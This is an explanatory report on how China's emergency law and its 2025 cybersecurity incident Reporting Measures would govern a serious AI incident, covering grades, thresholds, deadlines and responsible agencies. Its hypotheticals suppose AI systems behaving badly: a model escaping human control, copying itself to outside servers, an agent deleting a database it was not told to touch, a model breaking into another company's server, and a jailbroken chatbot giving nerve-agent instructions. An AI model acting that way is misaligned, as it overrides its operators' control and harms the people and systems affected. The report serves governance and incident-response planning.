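# AI incident reporting and emergency response in China

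## How China's emergency system and its AI regulators are organised

China has no law written for a serious AI accident. If an AI system caused serious harm there, or came close to it, officials would have to combine a general emergency law, cybersecurity reporting rules, government emergency plans and non-binding AI safety guidance to work out who must report it, which officials take charge and what they may order. The hard case is a frontier model, meaning a highly capable general-purpose one. Such a model might help a terrorist group make a weapon, thieves might copy it, or it might start acting outside human direction in a way that its operators could not readily stop, which specialists call loss of control.

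China still relies on older rules for AI emergencies, but its leadership wants something better. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for monitoring AI, warning of its risks and responding to emergencies (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, was still asking for faster progress on specific AI laws (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

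### Which documents bind whom

Chinese legal rules are ranked, and a rule's rank largely determines whether an authority can punish a company for ignoring it. Laws, which the National People's Congress (NPC, the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the Constitution. Administrative regulations from the State Council, the central government's cabinet, rank next, followed by departmental rules from the ministries, which are often titled "measures". The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes as semi-constitutional, sets this order.

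Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to the duties of companies or citizens, or enlarge its own powers, unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds. A ministry that wanted to require AI developers to report near misses (dangerous events or findings that have not yet caused harm) would therefore first need a basis in one of these. Departmental rules rank equally with one another, and the State Council decides when two of them conflict. When a subject falls to more than one ministry, as AI incidents do, the ministries have to write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

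An emergency plan (*yu'an*) is not part of this ranking. The State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于印发《突发事件应急预案管理办法》的通知* (2024), a notice on how to manage such plans, defines one as a scheme that a government, company or other organisation draws up in advance to respond quickly and in good order. Government plans are instructions to officials, and mostly set out the chain of command, the grades of response and each department's tasks. The National Overall Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, whose main contents appear in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, makes local Party and government leaders answerable for the response. It also instructs the organisation involved to contain the event and report it truthfully, but the legal force of that instruction has to come from statutes and from orders the government issues during the event.

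Companies also write their own emergency plans, and some are required to. The Ministry of Emergency Management's *生产安全事故应急预案管理办法* (2019) makes the head of a business responsible for drawing up and carrying out an emergency plan for work-safety accidents. It cites two laws and a State Council regulation, the kind of legal basis that Article 91 requires. However, it is not clear that a misbehaving AI model would count as a work-safety accident.

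| Document | Issued by | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Emergency Response Law, Cybersecurity Law | Companies and officials |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulations on work-safety emergencies | Companies and officials |
| Ministry measures | A ministry or several jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Companies and officials, within the limits of higher law |
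| Government emergency plan | Party and government bodies | National Overall Emergency Response Plan | Officials; companies only through laws and orders |
| Recommended standard | National standards bodies | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI security | Nobody directly |
| Guidance | Technical committees | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody |

The bottom two rows matter more than they may seem to. GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow it because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, it gives concrete criteria for the security assessments that many public AI services must pass before launch under the 2023 Interim Measures. The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with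 comparable guidance. They point to standards on labelling AI-generated content that have already taken effect.

### The Emergency Response Law and its four phases

China's general statute for disasters is the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). The law dates from 2007, and the revised version took effect on 1 November 2024. China Daily (2024) highlighted a clearer system of command among the changes. Article 2 defines an emergency as an event that occurs suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and calls for emergency measures. Because the definition includes events that "may cause" harm, an AI incident could qualify before anyone is hurt. But the event must still be sudden, and a laboratory finding that a model could help design a pathogen does not clearly meet that requirement.

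China's emergency response law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), divides the work into four phases. In the first, prevention and preparedness, governments write plans, survey hazards and stock supplies. Every organisation, including AI developers, must assess its own hazards regularly, deal with them, and report possible emergencies to the local government or the relevant department. The law also requires specific emergency plans from mines, builders, handlers of dangerous goods and operators of crowded places, but does not list AI developers among them.

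Monitoring and early warning come next. When a natural disaster, accident or public health emergency looks likely, local governments issue a warning in one of four colours, rising from blue through yellow and orange to red. Under a blue or yellow warning, officials mostly monitor the situation more closely and advise the public. Under an orange or red warning, they can also put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people and close premises.

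The government's powers are strongest in the response phase. After an accident, the government in charge may restrict the use of equipment and facilities, halt business activity that could spread the harm, requisition property and demand information from companies. In a public-order emergency it may also control the electricity supply within a given area. The wording does not prevent officials from using these powers on a data centre, though lawmakers presumably had factories and riots in mind. In the last phase, recovery, the government lifts the measures, assesses the losses, establishes the cause and reports the lessons to the level of government above it.

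The July 2021 flood in Zhengzhou illustrates that a warning does not start an emergency response by itself, because a different body has to decide to act on it. *应急法概述*, a chapter on emergency law from Tsinghua University Press, opens with this case. The city's weather bureau had issued a red warning by 21:59 on 19 July. The provincial flood command raised its response from Level II to Level I, the highest, at 03:00 on 21 July, about 29 hours later. Any future alarm about an AI model would also need a separate decision to respond. After a State Council investigation of the flood, authorities disciplined 89 officials and arrested eight company employees.

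The law's penalties follow the same split. Under Article 95, officials face disciplinary action for late, false or concealed reports, among other failings. Article 96 applies to companies that neglect prevention or leave a known hazard in place, if an emergency of at least the second-lowest grade follows. The government can order such a company to stop business, suspend or revoke its licences and fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to a million in especially grave cases. The fine is small for a frontier developer, so an order to stop business would be the more serious penalty. The law forbids concealment by anyone with a duty to report, but it sets a specific penalty for it only for officials, so a fine for an AI developer that failed to report would have to come from another statute.

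### Four families of emergency

The law sorts emergencies into four families, and the national plan lists what belongs in each:

- Natural disasters include floods, storms, earthquakes and forest fires.
- Accidents cover industrial, transport and nuclear accidents, fires and pollution, and also cybersecurity, network-data and information-security incidents.
- Public health emergencies are epidemics, mass poisonings, and food and drug incidents.
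- Social security emergencies include crime, terrorism, mass unrest and financial shocks. The term refers to public order and has nothing to do with pensions.

AI is in none of these lists. Xinhua's text of the plan mentions AI safety once, among the things that officials should monitor, in a sentence that also lists the weather, crop pests and irregularities in finance. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The mention is some evidence of concern, but "classifies" is too strong, because being on a monitoring list does not assign AI incidents to a family, a grade or a commander. Local plans do not necessarily repeat the mention. ifeng's *《重庆市突发事件总体应急预案》出台* (2026) sets out Chongqing's new plan, which follows the national one closely but omits AI from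 its passage on monitoring.

Officials would therefore have to classify an AI incident by its effects. A cyberattack run by a model seems to fit the official category of accidents, a bombing planned with a model's help seems to be a social security emergency, and an outbreak from an engineered pathogen seems to be a public health emergency. These classifications are inferences, though the plan states that emergencies often overlap and instructs officials to analyse each one on its facts.

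An emergency's family affects how it is graded and which law applies. Accidents, natural disasters and public health emergencies have four grades, officially translated as especially serious, serious, relatively serious and common, while separate rules grade social security emergencies. A special statute for a family can take precedence over the general Emergency Response Law. Cao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that early in the Covid-19 epidemic local officials struggled to tell whether they were acting under the general law or the infectious disease law. The NPC Standing Committee has since passed a separate statute for public health emergencies, the *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025). Officials could easily be unsure which law covers a rogue AI model, given that they were unsure about an epidemic, a subject with decades of legislation behind it.

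### Graded and territorial responsibility

Under Article 17 of the NPC Standing Committee's law, the county government where an emergency occurs must act at once and report upwards, skipping a level if necessary. A higher government takes over when the county cannot cope. Under the national plan, command depends on the emergency's grade. Provincial Party committees and governments normally command the response to serious and especially serious emergencies, cities handle relatively serious ones, and counties handle the rest. For the gravest cases, the Party leadership and the State Council make the main decisions and can set up a national command. Chongqing, which ranks as a province, has a standing command under its Party secretary and mayor, ifeng reports.

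This arrangement suits floods better than software, because a developer may have its offices in Hangzhou, its servers in Inner Mongolia and its victims across many regions, and the law does not define where such an emergency "occurs". When several regions are involved, responsibility passes to the government above them, so a large AI incident would probably reach the central government quite quickly. Article 17 also allows a central ministry to take charge in place of local government, but only where a law or administrative regulation provides for it. On that wording, measures issued by a ministry would not be enough.

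### The agencies

Sheehan and Singer describe the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. As the CAC, it issues measures that companies must follow, including the 2025 Reporting Measures on cybersecurity incidents. The same organisation is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body for cyber policy, and the national emergency plan uses this Party name for it.

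The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and industry and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. It also shares responsibility for keeping communications working in any kind of emergency.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates crime, including online crime. Under the national plan, it coordinates the handling of major social security emergencies.

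The Ministry of State Security is responsible for intelligence and counter-espionage. The published national plan does not name the ministry, but according to China Daily's summary, a September 2026 article by its minister focused on foreign spies using AI to gather data and on AI-assisted attacks against critical infrastructure.

The Ministry of Emergency Management deals mainly with natural disasters and work-safety accidents. It also makes sure the country's emergency plans fit together, a task it took over from the State Council's General Office in 2018, according to an interview in the Xuancheng Petitions Bureau's *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读* (2024).

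CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issues technical warnings and helps handle cybersecurity incidents. Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC.

Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, calls the committee TC260 China's key body for cybersecurity standards. TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework and a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. The guide uses the four phases of the Emergency Response Law. The committee does not enforce rules.

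### Receiving a report, helping and commanding

Under Chinese law, the body that first hears of an incident, or understands it best, does not necessarily run the response. For example, an engineer who discovers that a model has copied itself to outside servers could report it to the local government, the competent department or a designated professional body under Article 60 of the NPC Standing Committee's law. The national plan adds the police emergency number, 110. Whoever receives the report must check it and deal with it, or pass it on at once if the matter is outside its remit, but receiving the report gives it no authority over the response that follows.

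Providing technical help does not give experts command of the response. In the national plan, expert groups advise the command and join the work on the ground when needed. Chongqing goes further, with "technical commanders" who direct the technical work on site, but they too act on the command body's instructions.

Command is the power to give binding orders. A command body's orders have the same legal force as those of the government that set it up, and that government is legally liable for them. Everyone who enters the scene comes under the on-site command. Under the national plan, Party committees and governments "organise and command" the response, while the Ministry of Public Security and the Party's cyberspace office only "coordinate" the handling of emergencies in their fields.

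## When an AI failure counts as a reportable cybersecurity incident

The most detailed rules for reporting an AI incident are the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Reporting Measures), which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. They bind network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, so a company that runs a public chatbot is covered. They do not mention AI, so an AI failure is reportable only if it meets the general definition of a cybersecurity incident and is severe enough to fall in the top three of four grades.

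An event that fails this test may still be reportable under another law. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the primary duties to report come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and the Reporting Measures add no new substantive duties. Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures In China* links the first law to cybersecurity incidents, the second to data security incidents and the third to breaches of personal information.

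### The definition

Article 12 of the Reporting Measures defines a cybersecurity incident by its cause, by what it harms and by its wider effect. An event has to satisfy all three parts.

The list of possible causes begins with human factors and attacks on networks. It also includes vulnerabilities and hidden dangers in a network, defects or failures in software or hardware, force majeure and "other factors". "Other factors" is the translation in Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from a Chinese law firm. The translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* has "not limited to" instead. Both translations leave the list open, so an unlisted cause can also qualify.

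The event must then harm a network, an information system, or the data or business applications inside one. The Cybersecurity Law, as Zhong Lun summarise it, uses "network" more broadly than everyday English does, to mean any system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information according to set rules. The Reporting Measures do not define "business applications", but the natural meaning is the programs an organisation uses to do its work, such as a bank's payment service or a company's chatbot.

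Finally, the event must have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Zhong Lun translate this list with "or", while DLA Piper (2025) use "and", which would require all three effects. "Or" is the better reading, because a company can reach a reportable grade through financial loss alone.

### The four grades

An annex to the Reporting Measures grades incidents as particularly major, major, relatively major or ordinary. The Chinese names match those of the four grades for accidents and natural disasters, though English translations vary. The annex draws on a recommended national standard, GB/T 20986-2023, but companies must use the annex because it is part of the Reporting Measures. The operator does the initial grading itself as soon as it learns of an incident, and must report any incident in the top three grades.

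The thresholds below come from the full translation in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), with one correction. Each figure is a minimum, so an incident that exactly reaches it falls in that grade.

| Criterion | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information leaked | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
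| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Critical information infrastructure completely down | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Its main functions down | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Important public websites unreachable | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of population affected | 30% of a city | 50% of a city | 50% of a province |
| People whose utilities, transport, medical care, shopping or other daily life suffers | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
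| Illegal content on a hacked site's homepage | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Illegal content on its other pages | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Shares of that content on social media | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Views or clicks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

The figure of 1 million people in the row on daily life is a correction. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million for both of the top two grades, which would make them identical on this criterion. The 2023 draft had 1 million for the major grade, so the second 10 million is probably an error.

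Critical information infrastructure means networks and systems that officials have designated because their failure would seriously harm national security or public welfare. Only for these systems is an outage of a few minutes reportable in itself. The websites in the table mainly belong to Party and government bodies and leading news outlets. The two lower grades also cover the sites of enterprises and institutions "at or above the municipal level". That phrase fits a state-owned company with an official rank better than a private AI developer, which has no such rank.

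An incident falls into a grade if it meets any one of that grade's criteria, and it takes the highest grade it reaches. Some criteria have no numerical threshold. For example, the theft of "important data", a legal category for data that matters to national security or the public interest, is graded by how serious a threat it poses. Each grade also includes a catch-all for other cybersecurity incidents with comparably serious consequences. The annex qualifies its figures with the word "generally", so they strongly indicate a grade but do not fully define it. An AI incident that meets none of the numerical thresholds may therefore still be reportable, but only if it is a cybersecurity incident.

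Companies will probably pay most attention to the thresholds of 1 million leaked personal records and 5 million yuan in direct losses. *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (2026), a guide to data incidents by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, identifies these as the thresholds businesses cross most easily. The firm advises companies to decide in advance how to count records and calculate losses, since they will have little time to do so during an incident.

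### A leak of 12 million records

Suppose a private company in China runs a chatbot with 12 million users. An attacker copies every user's account records, and the company takes the service offline for five hours to fix the vulnerability. The company's direct losses are 8 million yuan. The attacker changes nothing that the chatbot or the company's website shows to the public.

| Criterion | Facts | Grade on this criterion alone |
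|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 12 million people | Major |
| Direct economic loss | 8 million yuan | Relatively major |
| Outage | 5 hours | None for an ordinary private service |
| Daily life | 12 million people without a chatbot | Probably none |
| Illegal content | None | None |

The incident is major because it involves the personal information of 12 million people, which is above the 10 million threshold for that grade and below the 100 million threshold for the next. The company therefore has to report it, normally within four hours. The financial loss alone would also have made the incident reportable, but at a lower grade.

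The annex sets no general downtime threshold for commercial online services, so the outage matters less than it would if officials had designated the chatbot as critical information infrastructure. In that case, a complete outage of five hours would be a major incident by itself, and one of six hours would be particularly major.

Only the row on daily life leaves real room for argument. It covers utilities, transport, medical care, shopping and other aspects of work and daily life, and sets no minimum duration. If losing a chatbot counts, the 12 million users put the incident above the 10 million threshold for the highest grade. This reading seems too broad, since even a brief failure of any popular app would then rank with a province-wide blackout. The case for counting it would be much stronger if hospitals were using the model to run admissions.

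If the attacker had taken only 900,000 records, the company would still have had to report because of the 8 million yuan loss. With 900,000 records and a loss of 3 million yuan, the incident would most likely count as ordinary, and the Reporting Measures would not require a report. The Personal Information Protection Law would still apply to the leak. Han Kun notes that the data laws also require a company to tell the people affected unless it has taken effective steps that remove the risk to them.

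### What changed from the 2023 draft

The CAC opened a consultation on a draft of the Reporting Measures on 8 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*. The draft's definition of an incident was narrower. As reproduced in *《网络安全事件报告管理办法（征求意见稿）》— 运营者应对建议* (2024), by the consultancy Protiviti, it covered only events that were caused by human factors, defects or failures in software or hardware, natural disasters and the like, that harmed networks, information systems or their data, and that negatively affected society.

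This wording appears to come from the older National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan. A university's plan, *中国矿业大学网络安全事件应急预案*, cites the national plan and uses the same definition. The final Reporting Measures add network attacks and vulnerabilities to the causes, replace natural disasters with the wider term force majeure, and add effects on the country and the economy. They also newly cover harm to business applications, the change most likely to matter for AI.

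The CAC left the thresholds for personal information and financial loss unchanged from the draft's annex, *网络安全事件分级指南* (2023), but tightened those for critical information infrastructure. A complete outage now becomes relatively major after 10 minutes instead of 30, and major after one hour instead of two. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025) gives 30 minutes as the reporting threshold for such an outage, but this figure looks like it was left over from the draft.

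By contrast, the thresholds for the share of the population affected rose. An incident that disrupted life for 10% of a city's population would have been relatively major under the draft, but the final version requires 30%. For the two higher grades, the share rose from 30% to 50%. The final version also added medical care and shopping to the services whose disruption counts, which makes it somewhat easier for a failure in a hospital's or retailer's AI system to qualify.

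In the final text, the CAC also extended the deadline for the first report from one hour to four for most operators, and for the closing report from five working days to 30 days. The draft offered lighter treatment to a company that made its best efforts to reduce the harm but, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, the final text offers it only if the company actually reduced the harm.

### An unexpected act by a model as a cause

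Any online service could have leaked the records in the chatbot example. The definition is harder to apply when the model itself does something wrong. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, to tidy up its files, and the agent deletes a customer database that nobody told it to touch.

An AI agent's deletion of the wrong database could fit any of three causes on the list. Software that does this is defective in any normal sense of the word. Someone also gave the agent permission to delete files, which is a human factor. And because the list is open, a model's unexpected act could qualify as an "other factor" even if both of those arguments failed. A developer might object that the software had no defect or failure, because the model's behaviour came from its training rather than a faulty line of code, and the software that runs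 the model may have worked as intended. This objection has some force as a point about engineering, but it would not help the company much in law.

Cause is therefore the easiest part of the definition for an AI incident to satisfy. Misuse also satisfies it, since a person who tricks a model into helping with an attack is a human factor. Reporting the cause is harder, because the company must include a preliminary analysis of it and developers often cannot explain why a model acted as it did. The Reporting Measures allow a company to send the basic facts first and add the analysis afterwards, but they do not address cases where the cause remains unknown.

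### Whether a model is a "system"

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which is data. Once the model runs on servers and answers users, the servers and software together fit the Cybersecurity Law's broad definition of a network, and the service built on the model is a business application. So it hardly matters whether the model on its own counts as a "system", because another term in the definition of an incident will cover it. For instance, if thieves copied the weights, they would have stolen data, although the company would still have to show that the theft reached one of the thresholds.

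Whether the event harmed any of these things matters much more. Deleting the database clearly did harm them. But suppose a chatbot gives a user detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The servers are running normally, no data has leaked, and the chatbot is available to everyone else.

The best argument for including this case relies on the phrase "business applications". An application that does what its operator designed it to refuse is no longer working properly, which could be called harm to the application. The CAC added the phrase to a text that already covered systems and data, so it presumably meant to cover something more. The parent statute, the Cybersecurity Law, also gives some support. Its October 2025 amendments, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), added language on improving the security of AI programs, so lawmakers evidently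 regard AI security as part of cybersecurity.

The argument against treating a dangerous answer as a reportable incident is that the answer does not damage the chatbot. Harm to an application more naturally means that someone has broken, interrupted or altered it. The annex supports this reading, because it counts the spread of illegal content only when it follows an attack that altered a website or platform. A chatbot that produces such content without any tampering does not meet that criterion, however many people see it. The university plan mentioned above also leaves "information content security" incidents to separate rules, though this is weak evidence about the Reporting Measures, whose annex draws on a newer standard.

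The narrower reading is more convincing for a bad answer by itself, but much less so if an attacker has changed the model's weights or standing instructions to produce such answers, because the attacker has then tampered with data and an application. A jailbreak, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards through clever wording alone, is an intermediate case because it resembles an attack but usually leaves the model unchanged. The CAC could settle the question by issuing brief guidance.

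### Harm outside networks

The annex takes physical consequences into account. It grades incidents that cut off heating or disrupt hospitals by the number of people affected, and its catch-all provisions refer to national security and social order in general. This might suggest that a disease outbreak or an explosion involving AI would be reportable because of its scale alone.

The scale of harm affects only an incident's grade. To count as a cybersecurity incident, an event must first have harmed a network, a system, data or an application, however many people it hurt. If a terrorist group used a chatbot's advice to grow a pathogen, and the chatbot worked normally throughout, the outbreak would probably not be a cybersecurity incident. The developer's duty to report would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Emergency Response Law's general requirement that organisations report possible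 emergencies.

Physical accidents are more likely to qualify, because AI often causes them through the computer systems that control machines. If a model crashes a chemical plant's control system and a tank explodes, the system has been harmed, and the explosion helps determine the incident's grade. The case is less clear if the model opens the wrong valve and the control system carries out the command correctly. This could count as harm to the plant's control application, which failed at its job, or as an industrial accident that left the computers undamaged. The first reading seems slightly better, because the application's whole purpose is to control the valves safely, but a company that preferred not to report could reasonably argue for the second.

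### Harm that has not happened yet

The Reporting Measures define an incident as an event that causes harm and has a negative effect, while the Emergency Response Law also covers events that "may cause" harm. In the Measures' definition, a vulnerability is only a possible cause of an incident, so finding one before anybody exploits it is not an incident. Other rules partly fill this gap. Han Kun notes that companies must report security vulnerabilities in network products to a platform run by MIIT.

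Most near misses with frontier models therefore seem to fall outside the Reporting Measures. If a developer's own tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would have no duty under these rules to tell the CAC, because nothing would yet have harmed a network. A report on an actual incident must describe likely further harm, but the prospect of harm does not by itself trigger the duty to report.

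Whether an incident is reportable is more debatable when it does real but small harm to a network and poses a large danger. Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's server, and engineers stop it within minutes. Nobody has lost 5 million yuan or leaked a million records, so the incident could be reportable only under the catch-all for incidents that threaten national security or the public interest. In Morgan Lewis' translation, an incident qualifies as relatively major under this catch-all if it poses a relatively serious threat *or* has a relatively serious impact. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's version uses *and*, which would exclude a break-in that did little damage. The Chinese text of the 2023 draft has only a comma between the two phrases, so it could mean either. The annex supports "or", because it treats a sufficiently serious threat as enough when data is stolen.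 On that reading the break-in could be reportable, but the company would be the first to judge how serious the threat was.

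## Who must report, to whom and how fast

An operator that grades an incident as relatively major or worse must report it within one to four hours. The deadline and the recipient depend on what the incident affects and the type of operator. The CAC's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), official answers to journalists, describes the whole reporting chain.

### The reporting chain

The shortest deadline applies when an incident involves critical information infrastructure. The operator must tell its protection department and the police as soon as it can, and within an hour. The protection department is the regulator for the operator's industry, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide by a Beijing law firm for Japan's trade promotion agency. If the incident is major or particularly major, the protection department has half an hour to tell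 the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.

Central Party and government departments, and the institutions directly under them, have two hours to report to their own department's cyberspace office. Everyone else has four hours to report to the CAC office of their province. If the incident is in the top two grades, whichever office receives the report must tell the national CAC within one hour. A provincial office must inform other relevant departments in the province at the same time.

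| Who reports | First report goes to | Deadline | Onward deadline to the national CAC | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, where critical information infrastructure is involved | Protection department and police | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Central Party or government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Any other network operator | Provincial CAC | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |

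The deadlines for passing reports on apply to the agencies, not the companies. JETRO's table is easy to misread on this point because it lists the half-hour and one-hour limits in the rows for operators. The CAC's answers give no deadline for passing on reports of a relatively major incident, so the national CAC might not hear of one quickly.

The time limit most likely runs from when the operator learns of the incident, since an operator can't report something it hasn't noticed. In China Law Library's translation, the operator must grade and report an incident when it learns of it. However, a note to the reporting form in JETRO's guide sets the limit at four hours from when the incident occurs. The difference could matter for AI, because a company might find out what an agent did only by reading its logs days later.

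Some English-language accounts gave one hour as the deadline for companies in general. Daily Security Review's *China Mandates 1-Hour Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Under New CAC Rules* applied it to major incidents, and Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents* (2025) applied it to "particularly serious" ones. Both are wrong for most companies, because the operator's deadline is shortened by the involvement of critical information infrastructure rather than by the severity of the incident. The 2023 draft gave operators one hour, which may explain the mistake. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) correctly gives a range of one to four hours.

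### The usual route for an AI developer

A private AI developer would normally report to its provincial CAC office within four hours. A company in Hangzhou, for example, would report to the Zhejiang office. The same applies to foreign companies that build or operate networks in China, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025). A research institute directly under a central ministry would have two hours to report within its ministry. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules, so a developer working on classified projects might not use any of these routes.

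The deadline is less clear when a developer's model disrupts somebody else's critical infrastructure. Suppose a power grid relies on a model that runs on the developer's servers, and the model's failure shuts down part of the grid. Mayer Brown and JETRO apply the one-hour deadline to operators of critical infrastructure, which would give the grid company one hour and the developer four. But the CAC's wording covers any network operator when an incident involves such infrastructure, so the developer might also have only one hour. The first reading is more convincing, because the developer may have no protection department to report to. Still, a developer in this position would be unwise to wait four hours.

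The developer may also have to help its customer report. Under Article 5 of the Reporting Measures, operators must use contracts or other means to require their cybersecurity and system maintenance providers to tell them promptly about incidents and help with the report. A developer that runs a hospital's AI system would probably count as such a provider, but one that only sells the hospital access to a model might not. The duty falls on the customer, and Han Kun warn that a supplier's delay can leave the customer liable. Mayer Brown therefore recommend that contracts set deadlines for suppliers and give customers the right to audit them.

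Han Kun observes that the Chinese subsidiaries of multinational companies often wait for headquarters to approve a report, while headquarters is used to the 72 hours that European data protection law allows. The firm advises these companies to authorise their staff in China to report without waiting for approval.

### What the reports contain

The first report should cover:

- the organisation and the systems involved;
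- when and where the incident happened or came to light, its type and grade, the harm so far, and what the operator has done about it, with details of any ransom demand;
- how the incident is likely to develop and what further harm it may cause;
- a preliminary analysis of the cause;
- leads for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, their route and the vulnerabilities they used;
- the operator's next steps and any help it needs;
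- how well the operator has preserved the scene;
- anything else that is relevant.

Mayer Brown translates the item about the scene as "existing cybersecurity measures", while JETRO's version refers to protecting the scene of the incident. JETRO's version makes more sense because the item appears next to a request for leads. After an AI incident, protecting the scene would presumably mean keeping the logs, the prompts and the exact version of the model, although the Reporting Measures do not mention any of these.

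An operator that cannot yet establish the cause, impact or likely development may send only the first two items and add the rest later. Sources give different deadlines for the rest. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) and Mayer Brown give "promptly", China Law Library gives 24 hours, and JETRO gives 72 hours. The Reporting Measures probably require "promptly", with 72 hours as the working limit, since JETRO's figure also appears in the note to its form. The 24-hour figure may come from the 2023 draft. Operators must also send an update whenever the situation changes significantly or the investigation makes important progress.

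JETRO bases its copy of the form on the one in the CAC's WeChat mini program. The operator has to tick a type of incident, such as malicious software, cyberattack, data security, equipment failure or breach of operating rules, and cite the provision that justifies how it graded the incident. The form has no box for AI or harmful content. A developer whose model acted unexpectedly would probably tick "abnormal incident" or "other". The form also offers "security hidden danger" as a type and "ordinary" as a grade, so a company could apparently use it to report a near miss voluntarily.

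The operator must send a closing report through the same channel within 30 days of finishing its response. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* says the report must cover the cause, the response, the damage, who was responsible, what the operator has corrected and what it has learned. This deadline suits a server failure, which has a clear end. But if thieves have copied a model's weights, the developer may never recover every copy, and the Reporting Measures do not specify when its response would count as finished.

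Operators can report through a hotline (12387), a website, the WeChat mini program, CNCERT's WeChat account, email or fax. In its answers, the CAC does not explain how reports made through these national channels reach the right provincial office. It is also unclear whether calling the hotline would satisfy the duty to report critical infrastructure incidents to the protection department and the police within one hour.

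Individuals and social organisations can use the same channels, and the Reporting Measures encourage them to report the more serious incidents. An engineer at an AI company could therefore call the hotline if the company did not report an incident, but none of the Measures' 14 articles protects an employee who does this.

### Other reports the same event can require

A report to the provincial CAC may be only one of several required reports. Other laws set their own reporting triggers and recipients, and some apply to events that fall below the thresholds in the Reporting Measures or are not cybersecurity incidents.

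| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information has leaked, or been altered or lost, or may be | Personal information authority and, usually, the people affected | No fixed number of hours |
| Data security incident | Competent department and users | Promptly |
| Security flaw in a product or service that endangers national security or the public interest | Competent department | 24 hours |
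| Security vulnerability in a network product | MIIT's vulnerability platform | 2 days |
| Suspected crime, such as hacking | Local police | 24 hours |
| Cybersecurity incident in business that the central bank regulates | The central bank | As little as 1 hour |
| Illegal content from a public generative AI service, or illegal use of one | Competent department | No fixed number of hours |

Han Kun gives the deadlines for reporting to the police, MIIT and the central bank. The central bank's rule would normally bind a bank that uses a model, not the model's developer.

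The duty to report leaks of personal information covers some near misses. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which JETRO quotes, applies when a leak "may" occur as well as when one has occurred, so a developer that found a bug exposing users' conversations might have to notify the authority before anyone had exploited it. The notice must explain what information is involved, the cause, the possible harm, what the company has done and how people can protect themselves. If a company decides it has removed the risk and need not tell individuals, the authority can overrule it. Han Kun calls the decision whether to tell users one of the hardest in practice, because telling them may cause a public outcry, but a company that stays silent faces a heavier penalty if the risk remains.

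Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, quoted in 新华网's *公安网安部门公布多起不履行数据安全保护义务案* (2026), a company that finds a data security flaw must fix it at once, but has to report only when an incident happens. For industry and telecoms, MIIT's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* defines a data security incident to include illegally obtaining data in a way that harms national security, the public interest or somebody's legal rights. Stealing a model's weights could fit this definition without reaching any of the numerical thresholds in the CAC's annex.

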